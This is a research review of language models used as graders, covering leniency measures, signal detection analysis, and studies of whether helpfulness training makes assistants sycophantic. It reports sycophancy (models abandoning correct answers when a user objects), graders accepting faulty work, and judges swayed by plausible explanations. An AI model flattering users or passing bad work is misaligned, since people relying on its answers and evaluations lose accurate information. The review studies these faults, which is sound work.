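# Dedicated judge and reward models compared with general assistants as graders

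## Kinds of grader and what leniency means

Language models now grade much of the text that other language models produce. Developers use the grades to compare systems, filter training data, pick the best of several drafts and provide the reward in further training. Human experts remain the standard of comparison, but their time is expensive. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Consensus* that labelling the feedback five models wrote on 366 faulty student programs takes about 200 person-hours.

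A grader is any model that scores, accepts, rejects or compares a model's outputs. Some graders are general assistants, which are chat models prompted to judge. Others are dedicated evaluators, which are trained specifically to evaluate. General assistants often pass work that should fail, and one suspected cause is their training to be helpful and agreeable. If so, a model trained separately for evaluation might not have this fault. However, most dedicated evaluators start from an assistant's weights or learn from an assistant's verdicts, so they may have it too.

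### Stages of assistant training

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good replies. In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and the developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kinds of reply more likely. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026), who worked on such methods at OpenAI, describes the target of this stage as writing "that human raters prefer". Many models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as proofs and code. The following sections refer to instruction tuning and preference training together as helpfulness training.

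None of these stages has accurate grading as its aim. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return probabilities, points out that neither pretraining nor preference training requires the stated probability of an answer to match how often it is right. Instruction tuning can even increase overconfidence, according to earlier work cited in *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026). In preference training, raters may favour replies that agree with them, which would teach the model sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Whether a model that has learned to agree with users also passes bad work is an empirical question.

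### Four kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a general assistant that is prompted to grade, with its weights unchanged. It receives instructions or a rubric, the original request, one or more outputs to grade, and sometimes a reference answer. It writes a verdict as text, often with reasons. In *Verdict*, Kalra and Tang (2025) describe flexibility as the main advantage, since a new prompt is enough to make the grader assess a different quality. They describe sensitivity to the prompt's wording as a main weakness.

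A fine-tuned judge takes the same kind of input and also writes a verdict, usually with reasons, but its weights are different. Developers start with an existing language model, often one already trained to be helpful, and train it further on graded outputs. The grades may come from people or from a stronger model. Kalra and Tang report that some fine-tuned judges with only 7 billion parameters perform about as well as leading closed models.

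A classic reward model reads a request and one reply and returns a single number. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes the usual construction as a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Its starting weights therefore come from a language model, often an assistant. The score is used to train other models and has no natural threshold between bad and good (see the section on reward models). Some newer reward models write text before they score, which makes them similar to fine-tuned judges.

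Decision models, the most recent kind of grader, return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The company TypeSafe launched the decision model Jev in September 2026. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, lists the three types of question it takes: yes/no, a choice among named options, and a score along a series of described levels. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on another decision model, gives the example of a parcel that arrived damaged. When asked what an agent should do next, the model should return 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking for more information. To grade a reply, a decision model takes the request and the reply as context, along with a question such as whether the reply is correct.

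Jev's weights and training recipe are not public. Most other decision models are fine-tuned language models, and five of the eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen family. Geuter and colleagues show that such a model can differ very little from an assistant. They gave an instruction-tuned assistant a question with lettered options and, instead of letting it write, read off the scores it assigned to A, B, C and so on as the next token. They then converted the scores into probabilities that sum to one, using a standard formula called the softmax. With no further training, the open model Gemma 4 31B reached 79.6 on their combined measure of accuracy and calibration, against 80.1 for Jev. The score rose to 89.0 after they trained a correction to the letter scores together with LoRA adapters, which are small additional weight matrices that leave the original weights frozen.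 The correction starts at zero, so before this training the decision model is the same as the assistant, except that its letter scores are read instead of a written answer.

In the same project, an assistant's habits could also enter through the training data. For about 89% of the 261,561 training questions, the target answer came wholly or half from a teacher model, Qwen3.8-27B answering with reasoning. If such a teacher says yes too readily, a model that learns its labels perfectly will do the same. Labels from careful human experts, or labels that are correct by construction, would push a model away from leniency, whatever its starting weights. Evaluator training could therefore remove an assistant's leniency or carry it over, and which one happens may depend on the starting model, the labels, or both.

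### Measures of leniency

Leniency is a grader's tendency to err towards acceptance, or towards scores above the reference. The reference is whatever a given test treats as the truth: an expert's label, a known correct answer, or an error that the testers planted.

Two rates describe the errors of a grader that accepts or rejects outputs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly good outputs that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of truly bad outputs that it rejects. The false positive rate (FPR), 1 − TNR, is the share of truly bad outputs that it accepts. Jain and colleagues measured these rates for 14 language models that checked feedback on student programs. TPR was mostly above 96% and TNR mostly below 25%.

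For graders that give scores, the corresponding measure is the mean score offset, the average of the grader's score minus the reference score. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines leniency this way, as the number of items the judge credits on a ten-item checklist minus the true number. A positive offset means the grader is lenient on average, but a small offset does not mean it is accurate. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges scored above the human experts. One of the four, Grok 4.3, had an offset of only about 2 points because its errors went in both directions and largely cancelled, but it differed from the experts by 13 points on a typical item, the most of the five judges.

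Central tendency can also look like leniency. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reviews reports that language-model graders cluster their scores in the middle of the scale. Such a grader scores poor work too high and excellent work too low. On a test set of mostly poor work, its offset will be positive even though it is not lenient in general.

### Discrimination and criterion

A grader may have a low TNR because it cannot tell bad outputs from good ones, or because it tells them apart reasonably well but accepts outputs too readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception and memory, separates these two causes.

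The theory supposes that each output gives the grader some amount of apparent quality, and that the grader accepts when this amount exceeds a threshold. Good outputs have higher apparent quality on average, but there is scatter in both groups and the two distributions overlap. In the equal-variance model, both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between their means in units of that standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the means. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, which in the terms used for graders are:

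d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.96) is about 1.75. A d′ of 0 means the grader cannot tell good from bad. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the grader is lenient, and a positive c means the grader is strict. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses these meanings. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when language models act, keeps the minus sign.

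A judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, close to the values that Jain and colleagues found, has an FPR of 0.75. Since z(0.96) is about 1.75 and z(0.75) is about 0.67, its d′ (the difference) is about 1.08 and its c (half the negated sum) is about −1.21. If the threshold moved to the midpoint between the two means and discrimination stayed the same, each mean would lie 0.54 standard deviations from the threshold, and TPR and TNR would both be about 0.705.

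| | Lenient judge | Neutral judge |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.96 | 0.705 |
| TNR | 0.25 | 0.705 |
| d′ | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| c | −1.21 | 0 |
| Accuracy if 92.5% of outputs are good | 91% | 70.5% |
| Share accepted if 92.5% are good | 94% | 67% |
| Accuracy if 50% of outputs are good | 60.5% | 70.5% |
| Share accepted if 50% are good | 85.5% | 50% |

About 92.5% of the outputs in Jain and colleagues' data were good. With that mix, the lenient judge looks far better, even though it accepts three in four bad outputs. It is still slightly less accurate than a judge that accepts everything, which would be right about 92.5% of the time. With equal numbers of good and bad outputs, the ranking reverses. High accuracy on a test set with few bad outputs is therefore poor evidence that a grader can catch them.

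The mean offset also changes with the mix of good and bad outputs. On a yes/no scale, it equals the share accepted minus the share truly good. For the lenient judge, that is about 2 percentage points in the first case and 35.5 in the second. The neutral judge has an offset of −25 points when most outputs are good, so it would look harsh by that measure alone. A threshold at the midpoint is not always best. When bad outputs are rare and both kinds of error are equally bad, a lenient threshold makes fewer errors in total. Leniency is harmful when bad outputs are common, or when accepting a bad output is worse than rejecting a good one.

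Of the 14 models that Jain and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.07 and a c of about −0.45, so it was stricter than the lenient judge in the example but no better at telling good from bad.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. The explanations lowered the criterion, c, by 0.39 to 0.45 on average and did not clearly change average d′. The rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges also accepted more right answers.

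The remedy depends on which fault the grader has. If only its criterion is at fault, a stricter threshold may be enough. For example, the user of a decision model can require a probability of 0.9 for "correct" instead of 0.5. Better calibration does not always make a grader stricter. Temperature scaling, which Geuter and colleagues use, makes probabilities less extreme without changing the preferred answer, so a yes above 0.5 stays a yes. If the grader discriminates poorly between correct and incorrect answers, moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

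Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if the two distributions differ in spread, d′ varies with the threshold and no longer measures discrimination alone. A single pair of TPR and TNR is not enough to check for this, so analysts need graded ratings, which give a pair of rates for every possible cut-off. The curve through these points is the ROC curve, and the area under it measures discrimination with fewer assumptions. The area does not measure the threshold, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that two models with identical areas can have very different criteria. A very lenient grader may also accept every good output in the sample, which makes z(TPR) infinite. Analysts then have to apply a small correction, for example adding 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total.

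### Single outputs and pairs

All of this concerns pointwise grading, in which the grader scores one output on its own. In pairwise comparison, the grader chooses the better of two outputs, and its criterion does not affect the choice. If a lenient grader adds the same bonus to the apparent quality of everything it reads, the difference between the two outputs stays the same, and so does the choice. Stanislaw and Todorov make the same point about forced-choice tasks in psychology, which they consider suitable only for measuring discrimination.

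Under the equal-variance model, the expected share of correct choices between a good and a bad output is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The √2 appears because the scores of both outputs vary. Both judges in the table have a d′ of 1.08, so each should choose correctly about 78% of the time, although one rejects 25% of bad outputs and the other 70.5%. A judge forced to choose between two bad outputs still picks one as the winner.

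This limits what many published comparisons of graders can show about leniency. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares 14 decision models with four general assistants, and its main accuracy figures come from comparing pairs of responses and from picking the best of several. In one method, the decision model does grade pointwise. It answers a checklist of yes/no questions about each response separately, covering for instance correctness, completeness and focus, and the response's score is the average of the answers on a log-odds scale. But accuracy still depends only on which response scores higher, so it would not change if a model leaned towards yes by the same amount on every question.

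Leniency cancels out in a comparison only if it is uniform. A grader that is generous to confident prose and strict with hesitant prose will choose wrongly when the worse answer is the confident one. Leniency can also affect comparisons based on a coarse scale. If nearly every answer gets 9 or 10 out of 10, many pairs tie, and the grader loses distinctions it could otherwise have made. A comparison that allows the verdict "neither is acceptable" also needs a criterion for acceptability, which a lenient grader can set too low.

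Length bias, position bias and self-preference are different faults from leniency. A grader with length bias favours longer outputs whatever their quality, one with position bias favours an output for its place in the order, and one with self-preference scores its own outputs higher. Each bias depends on a feature that one output has and another lacks, so testers can expose it with pairs by swapping the order or padding one answer and checking whether the verdict changes. A grader that sees one response at a time cannot show position bias between two. For a similar reason, Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their study, in which five of the nine bias tests change the order of the responses or refer to them by label.

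A grader can have any of these biases and still be strict overall, and training that removes one may not affect another. In pointwise data, however, these biases are easy to confuse with leniency. If every output in a test set is long, a grader with length bias will score the whole set too high. Self-preference will have the same effect if the grader wrote all the outputs. To distinguish either bias from leniency, a test set needs outputs of varied length from several sources, with reference labels for both good and bad outputs.

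## Leniency in general assistants and whether helpfulness training causes it

### Feedback on student programs

The rates in the worked example come from a large test of general assistants as graders. Jain and colleagues had 14 assistants write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments. Each assistant graded the feedback from all 14, including its own. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the assistants. They counted a comment as valid if it identified a mistake, suggested an improvement or simply explained the code, and as invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that was not in the program. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude Opus 3.

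The graders accepted most of the invalid comments, even though their prompt contained the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version, the test results, a worked example and an instruction to find the student's mistakes before judging the comments. Their errors also overlapped. About 58% of the valid comments got a correct verdict from all 14 graders, compared with 2% of the invalid ones, and about a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14.

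When graders miss the same errors, voting helps little. Jain and colleagues estimated the share of valid comments for each of six labelled assistants and compared methods by their largest error. The worst single grader was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote reduced this to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 after they repaired many of the verdicts that graders had returned in the wrong format. The majority vote correctly rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments.

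A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 graders call it invalid, brought the largest gap down to 2.8 points. Its true negative rate (TNR) was 30.9%, so about seven in ten invalid comments still passed. The veto estimates the total number of valid comments well mainly because its errors offset each other. In a typical set of 100 comments, it wrongly rejects about four and wrongly accepts about five. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

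### Correcting the total

A developer who only wants to know what share of a model's outputs is good can leave the verdicts alone and correct the total. Let g be the true share of good outputs and P the share that the grader accepts. The grader accepts good outputs at the rate TPR and bad ones at the rate 1 − TNR, so:

P = g·TPR + (1 − g)(1 − TNR)

Solving for g gives:

g = (P − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

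The denominator is the difference between the rates at which the grader accepts good and bad outputs. For the lenient judge in the earlier table, with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, it is 0.21. A true difference of 5 points between two models therefore appears as a difference of about 1 point in the share accepted, and an error of 1 point in P becomes an error of almost 5 points in g. If TPR + TNR equals 1, the grader accepts good and bad outputs equally often, and P carries no information about g.

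Chance variation alone can then make the estimate imprecise. Suppose the true share is 92.5% and the developer knows both rates exactly. With 1,000 verdicts from the lenient judge, the standard error of g is still about 3.5 points. Expert labels on 58 outputs would give an equally precise estimate. Mistakes in the rates can also distort the result: a developer who enters a TPR of 0.98 instead of 0.96 gets an estimate of about 84.5% instead of 92.5%.

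A less lenient grader is easier to correct even when it is no better at telling good from bad, because the denominator depends on the grader's threshold as well as on its discrimination. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same d′ as the lenient judge but a stricter threshold. Its denominator is 0.373, so errors in P grow by a factor of 2.7, compared with 4.8 for the lenient judge.

Jain and colleagues estimated both rates for all 14 graders, rather than assuming them, together with the share of valid comments for all 14 assistants. They fitted these 42 unknowns to the 196 acceptance shares in their data. Their loss function penalises poor predictions of those shares and departures from the values that the human labels supply, with the heaviest weight on TNR. The method needs the human labels because, without them, the data fit equally well if every assistant is somewhat worse and every grader somewhat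 more lenient. The largest error without labels was 15.8 points. Labels for one assistant's comments made the method about as accurate as the best vote, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points. The 1.2-point figure is an average over the six possible choices of five assistants, not the largest of the six errors, because each choice leaves only one assistant for testing.

The method also assumes that a grader's TPR and TNR are the same for every model it grades. If a new model writes more convincing explanations than the older ones, its bad outputs may pass more often, and its corrected score will be too high.

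### Differences between graders and tasks

Other evidence suggests that assistants are not uniformly lenient. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five assistants score one another's answers on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions on general subjects, scored from 1 to 10. MindEval has 50 simulated mental-health support sessions, scored from 1 to 5. The table averages each grader's published scores over the five models it graded.

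| Grader | MT-Bench (1–10) | MindEval (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.99 | 3.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.79 | 4.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.96 | 3.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.79 | 3.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.55 | 3.38 |

Gemini was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench but only the third most lenient on MindEval, where its average score was below the panel's. It also gave the weakest model there a score of 1.69, lower than any other grader did. Llama was generous on both benchmarks. Qwen hardly distinguished between five models of very different strength on MT-Bench, giving them all moderate-looking scores between 7.87 and 8.02.

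All five graders had been through helpfulness training, yet they differed greatly in strictness. However, Zhu and colleagues measure each grader against the panel's average, so their method cannot detect whether all five are too generous by the same amount.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, compares model graders with people. Two models correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. An upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Averaging repeated scores from one grader made them more stable but no more accurate. Recalibrating on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that recalibration can fix. A grader's severity therefore seems to depend on the model version, prompt and task, so users have to measure it for their own setup.

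Leniency also depends on what accompanies an output. In Cai and colleagues' study of image questions, supporting explanations lowered the graders' criterion for accepting an answer but did not clearly change their discrimination, which was already poor. Even without explanations, the 14 graders leaned towards acceptance. On average, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.54 and a c of about −0.46.

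Cai and colleagues also tried explanations that did not support the answer. Generic text made the graders very slightly stricter, and explanations taken from a different question made them much stricter, with c rising by 0.95 on average. Explanations written with dedicated persuasion techniques lowered rejection no more than plain ones did. The graders apparently became lenient because the explanation made a specific and plausible case for the answer, not because of its length or rhetoric. When given a plausible explanation, graders accepted 36–39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. Warnings in the prompt and instructions to solve the question first gave limited and inconsistent protection.

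This effect also varied across graders. When explanations were present, the open-weight graders' rejection rates for wrong answers fell by about 20 points. The rates of four of the six proprietary graders fell by 4 to 13 points. The other two rejected more wrong answers, with rates rising by 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Does helpfulness training make models more sycophantic?

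Many assistants grade too leniently, though by very different amounts. The argument that helpfulness training causes this leniency assumes that the training makes models more sycophantic and that sycophantic models carry their tendency to agree into grading. If both assumptions are true, helpfulness training will lead assistants to accept bad work, and evaluators without that training might not accept it.

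In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether helpfulness training causes sycophancy in three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. They used three tests. In SycEval, a model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly, the user objects with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the score is the share of correct answers the model abandons. In the opinion test, the user states some personal views and asks a related question, and the score is the share of replies that match those views. ELEPHANT measures how often a model gives emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise when people ask for advice.

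| Test | Model | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
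| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. But helpfulness training also includes instruction tuning, and most of the increase on the opinion test and ELEPHANT came before preference training. From the pretrained to the released model, scores on these two tests rose by 20 to 34 points in every family, while SycEval scores fell by 10 to 23 points. So whether helpfulness training makes these models more sycophantic depends on the kind of sycophancy being measured.

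OLMo 3's largest single increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from the final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which is not helpfulness training. Stronger assistants that had been through preference training also wrote a good part of the instruction-tuning data, so preference training could be an indirect cause even where it has little direct effect.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They gave 13 copies of models from five families multiple-choice questions, with or without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability of each letter. Two quantities determine whether the answer changes. The gap is the log-probability lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces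 that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

Yao and colleagues found that every pretrained model they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. They made ten comparisons between kinds of suggestion for each model family and dataset, and the direction of the difference was the same in the pretrained and released models in 196 of 200 cases. Later training mainly made the gap larger, by a factor of 2 to 20. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its pretrained version even though the claim influences it just as much.

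The result was different in conversation. After the model had answered, the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative answer. The pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Most of the released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. Models were already abandoning answers this way after instruction tuning. Preference training then reduced the behavior in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

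A grader's task looks more like the single prompt than the conversation. The grader receives a finished output that is in effect presented as correct, and it usually hasn't given an answer of its own that it could abandon. If the resemblance holds, the relevant kind of deference comes largely from pretraining. Helpfulness training might still strengthen it, since in three of the five model families the released models gave a professor's or user's claim considerably more weight than the pretrained models did.

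In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) do find a large effect of preference training. They asked models factual questions, challenged the correct answers with 11 different objections, and counted how often the models gave in. For OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% after instruction tuning to 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage, but their rebuttals were so effective that the model already gave in about 60% of the time before preference training. Both groups found that preference training made the released versions of Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give in.

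The increase in OLMo 3 came from the pair of models that wrote the replies in its preference data. In half of the data, the preferred reply always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected reply from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies. Examples of agreement did not cause the increase. Only 4% of the preference data was multi-turn conversations, and just 11 examples contained a factual correction by the user, none of them sycophantic.

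In 15 further models trained on replies from other pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates. Filtering out suspicious examples hardly helped, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Six other methods that learn from contrasts between preferred and rejected replies had the same effect, while ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies produced less than half the increase. A developer can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic with data that would look normal to any reader.

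### Does sycophancy carry into grading?

The premise about grading has much weaker support. A sycophantic model agrees with the user in a chat, but in a typical grading prompt the user did not write the output and expresses no opinion of it, so it is unclear why sycophancy would make the grader lenient. A sycophantic model might even give harsher verdicts if the user asks for strict grading.

Indirect evidence is mixed on whether the sycophancy general assistants show in conversation carries over to grading. According to the literature review in *Sweet Talkers* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found in 2025 that conversational feedback from a user triggers sycophancy significantly more often than an evaluation task does. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) relies on a similar contrast, using a model's comment on an unnamed third person as the baseline for its independent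 opinion in order to minimise the pressure to agree. However, *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim moves with the stance implied by the prompt, found that all 18 models went along with claims much more readily under instructional prompts than in ordinary conversation. Grading prompts are also instructions, so they may have the same effect.

*Pander Score* also suggests a simple test. In conversation, current flagship models score from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to +28 (GLM-5.2). If sycophancy causes lenient grading, GLM-5.2 should accept more bad work than Claude Fable 5 when both are equally able to tell good work from bad. Such a correlation would not prove causation, because the models differ in many other ways. Showing causation would require an experiment that changes a model's sycophancy and then measures its grading.

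Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, come closest to doing so. They used activation steering on three models, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. To get the vector for a trait, they averaged the model's activations as it wrote replies showing the trait, then subtracted the average for replies showing its opposite. They did this for seven traits, including sycophancy, whose opposite was candour. Each model then graded 4,500 simulated student answers without steering and under 14 steered settings.

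Steering towards "good" or "optimistic" made the graders more lenient, and steering towards "evil" or "impolite" made them harsher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were at most 0.03 for the two Qwen models, but steering gpt-oss-20b towards "good" raised the average score it gave by 0.233. Steering towards sycophancy did not produce the most lenient grades in any of the three models, and steering towards candour did not produce the harshest, so general benevolence may affect grading more than sycophancy does. The shifts were similar for all types of simulated student, which is consistent with a change in grading criterion.

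These results show that a model's manner can affect its grades. Wu and Henriksson compared the steered grader's scores with the unsteered grader's, not with human scores for the same answers, so it is unclear whether steering makes a grader accept more bad answers relative to good ones. Steering is also cruder than training, and it often made these models' own answers worse.

Several experiments trained models in relevant ways but did not measure how leniently those models grade. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth increased sycophancy, but it used GPT-4o as the grader and never had the warm models grade. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes preference training against sycophancy on trivia questions, where the preferred reply disagrees with the user when the user is wrong and agrees when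 the user is right. A control model was trained on the same prompts with the preferred and rejected replies shuffled at random. The paper used these models to study whether internal signs of sycophancy carry over between tasks. Having the same models grade a set of good and bad outputs would directly test whether this training also affects leniency.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a small experiment in which agreement and grading are the same act. A model judges whether a user's addition is correct. It earns 1 for rejecting a wrong sum, 0 for rejecting a right one, and at least 1 for accepting a right one. For accepting a wrong sum it earns s, a number that represents how much the evaluator likes agreement. If p is the probability that the sum is right and s is no more than 1, the model earns more on average by accepting whenever:

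p > (1 − s) / (2 − s)

The threshold is one half when s = 0 and one third when s = 0.5, and the model should accept everything when s = 1. Rewarding agreement lowers the criterion without requiring any loss of discrimination. But the reward here acts directly on verdicts, so the design cannot show whether a model that learned to agree in conversation would also become lenient as a grader.

Graders can also influence assistants. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), rubrics written to emphasise certain prosocial values led graders to reward agreement, and training on the graders' scores made models more sycophantic.

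*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the pretrained and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B as graders. The graders scored texts on 24 criteria for each of three tasks, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper. As a basic check on each grader, the researchers mixed in texts made of scrambled words and required that real texts score higher at least 80% of the time. The pretrained Gemma model failed this check on all three tasks, with 75%, 47% and 63%, and the assistant version passed on all three. The pretrained Llama model gave only scores of 0 or 10, while its assistant version gave the same score on 67–95% of calls, depending on the task.

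Spangher and colleagues therefore decline to interpret the differences as effects of assistant training on taste or knowledge. At this size, the training that makes a model helpful also makes it able to follow a rubric, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Their main measure, the area under the ROC curve, would not reveal a shift in criterion anyway. Comparing a model after instruction tuning with the same model after preference training would avoid part of the problem, since both versions can follow instructions, but would miss any leniency that instruction tuning had already caused.

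No published experiment appears to have trained a model to be more or less sycophantic and then measured its TPR and TNR as a grader, so the claim that sycophancy carries into grading is untested. Assistants' high acceptance rates cannot confirm the claim, because other causes would also produce them.

### Other explanations for leniency

Assistants may appear lenient simply because they miss errors. Consider a grader that looks for errors and accepts any output in which it finds none. If it finds 22% of real errors and reports a nonexistent error in 4% of outputs, its TPR will be 96% and its TNR about 25%, as in the data of Jain and colleagues. Under signal detection theory, this grader would have a negative c and be classed as lenient, although it has no tendency to agree with anyone. The invalid comments that all 14 graders missed fit this explanation, since some of those errors may have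 been too hard for any of them to find. The results of Cai and colleagues also fit, since their graders answered only 52% of the image questions correctly themselves.

Weak error detection cannot fully explain the leniency, because plausible explanations made graders accept answers they had confidently rejected without them. This suggests that graders also rely on the author's account of the work. That reliance could partly explain the result on student programs, where the prompt attributed both the comments and the corrected program to a teaching assistant, although it warned that the comments might be invalid. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models already give more weight to a credible source, so a grader could defer to a teaching assistant without any helpfulness training. Jain and colleagues did not vary the attribution, so its effect on their graders is unknown.

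The two explanations can also work together. In Yao and colleagues' terms, a grader that barely notices an error has a small gap, so even a modest push from a confident author is enough to change its verdict. In that case, better error detection would reduce leniency even if the grader remained just as deferential.

A third possible cause is that models learn mostly from good examples. Instruction tuning pairs requests with good replies, so a model may come to treat a reply as probably good before it has examined it. Under the equal-variance model, a grader that expects a share g of outputs to be good, and considers both kinds of error equally bad, makes the fewest errors with this criterion:

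c = ln((1 − g) / g) / d′

In Jain and colleagues' data, 92.5% of comments are valid. At that rate, the best criterion for a judge with a d′ of 1.08 is about −2.33. The lenient judge's criterion of −1.21 is stricter than that, and would be optimal if about 79% of outputs were good. An expectation that most work is good could therefore produce all the leniency in this example, without any sycophancy.

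This explanation also lacks a direct test. If leniency comes from expecting bad work to be rare, a grader trained on equal numbers of good and bad outputs should become stricter, even if it starts as a very agreeable assistant. If the grader cannot find the errors, balanced examples will move its threshold but will not help it tell good work from bad.

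## Training a judge on rubric-scored feedback

If assistants are lenient partly because they learned from mostly good examples, the developers of a fine-tuned judge can change that by choosing different examples. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) describe in detail how they built such a dataset in *Prometheus*. They fine-tuned Meta's assistant Llama-2-Chat on 100,000 pieces of feedback written by GPT-4 to produce Prometheus, an open judge with 13 billion parameters, and a version with 7 billion.

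### How Prometheus learned to grade

Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand. Each rubric covers one quality, such as formality or cultural sensitivity, and describes what a response looks like at every score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 rubrics by reading four at a time, proposing a new one and paraphrasing it. It then wrote 20 instructions suited to each rubric, 20,000 in total, and a reference answer deserving a 5 for each instruction.

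In the last step, GPT-4 received a target score and wrote a response that would deserve it, along with feedback explaining the score. It did this once for every score on every instruction, so the dataset has exactly 20,000 responses at each of the five scores. The prompt also asked for responses as long as the reference answer, so responses at all five scores are about 200 tokens long and the judge cannot learn to reward length.

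Kim and colleagues built a test set, Feedback Bench, by the same procedure. One of its items looks like this, with the longer parts shortened:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | A children's author finds a story about Sam, a squirrel who sets out to save his forest, too serious and asks for a funnier version of one paragraph. |
| Response to grade | Sam looks at the forest, feels sad and afraid, and decides to go on a journey to save his home. |
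| Rubric | How well does the response use humour? 1: none, and the result is dull. 2: an attempt that feels forced. 3: some humour, not always well timed. 4: consistent humour. 5: expert humour that makes the exchange memorable. |
| Reference answer | A playful version that introduces Sam as "our furry hero", gives him a twitchy tail and goes on in the same style. |
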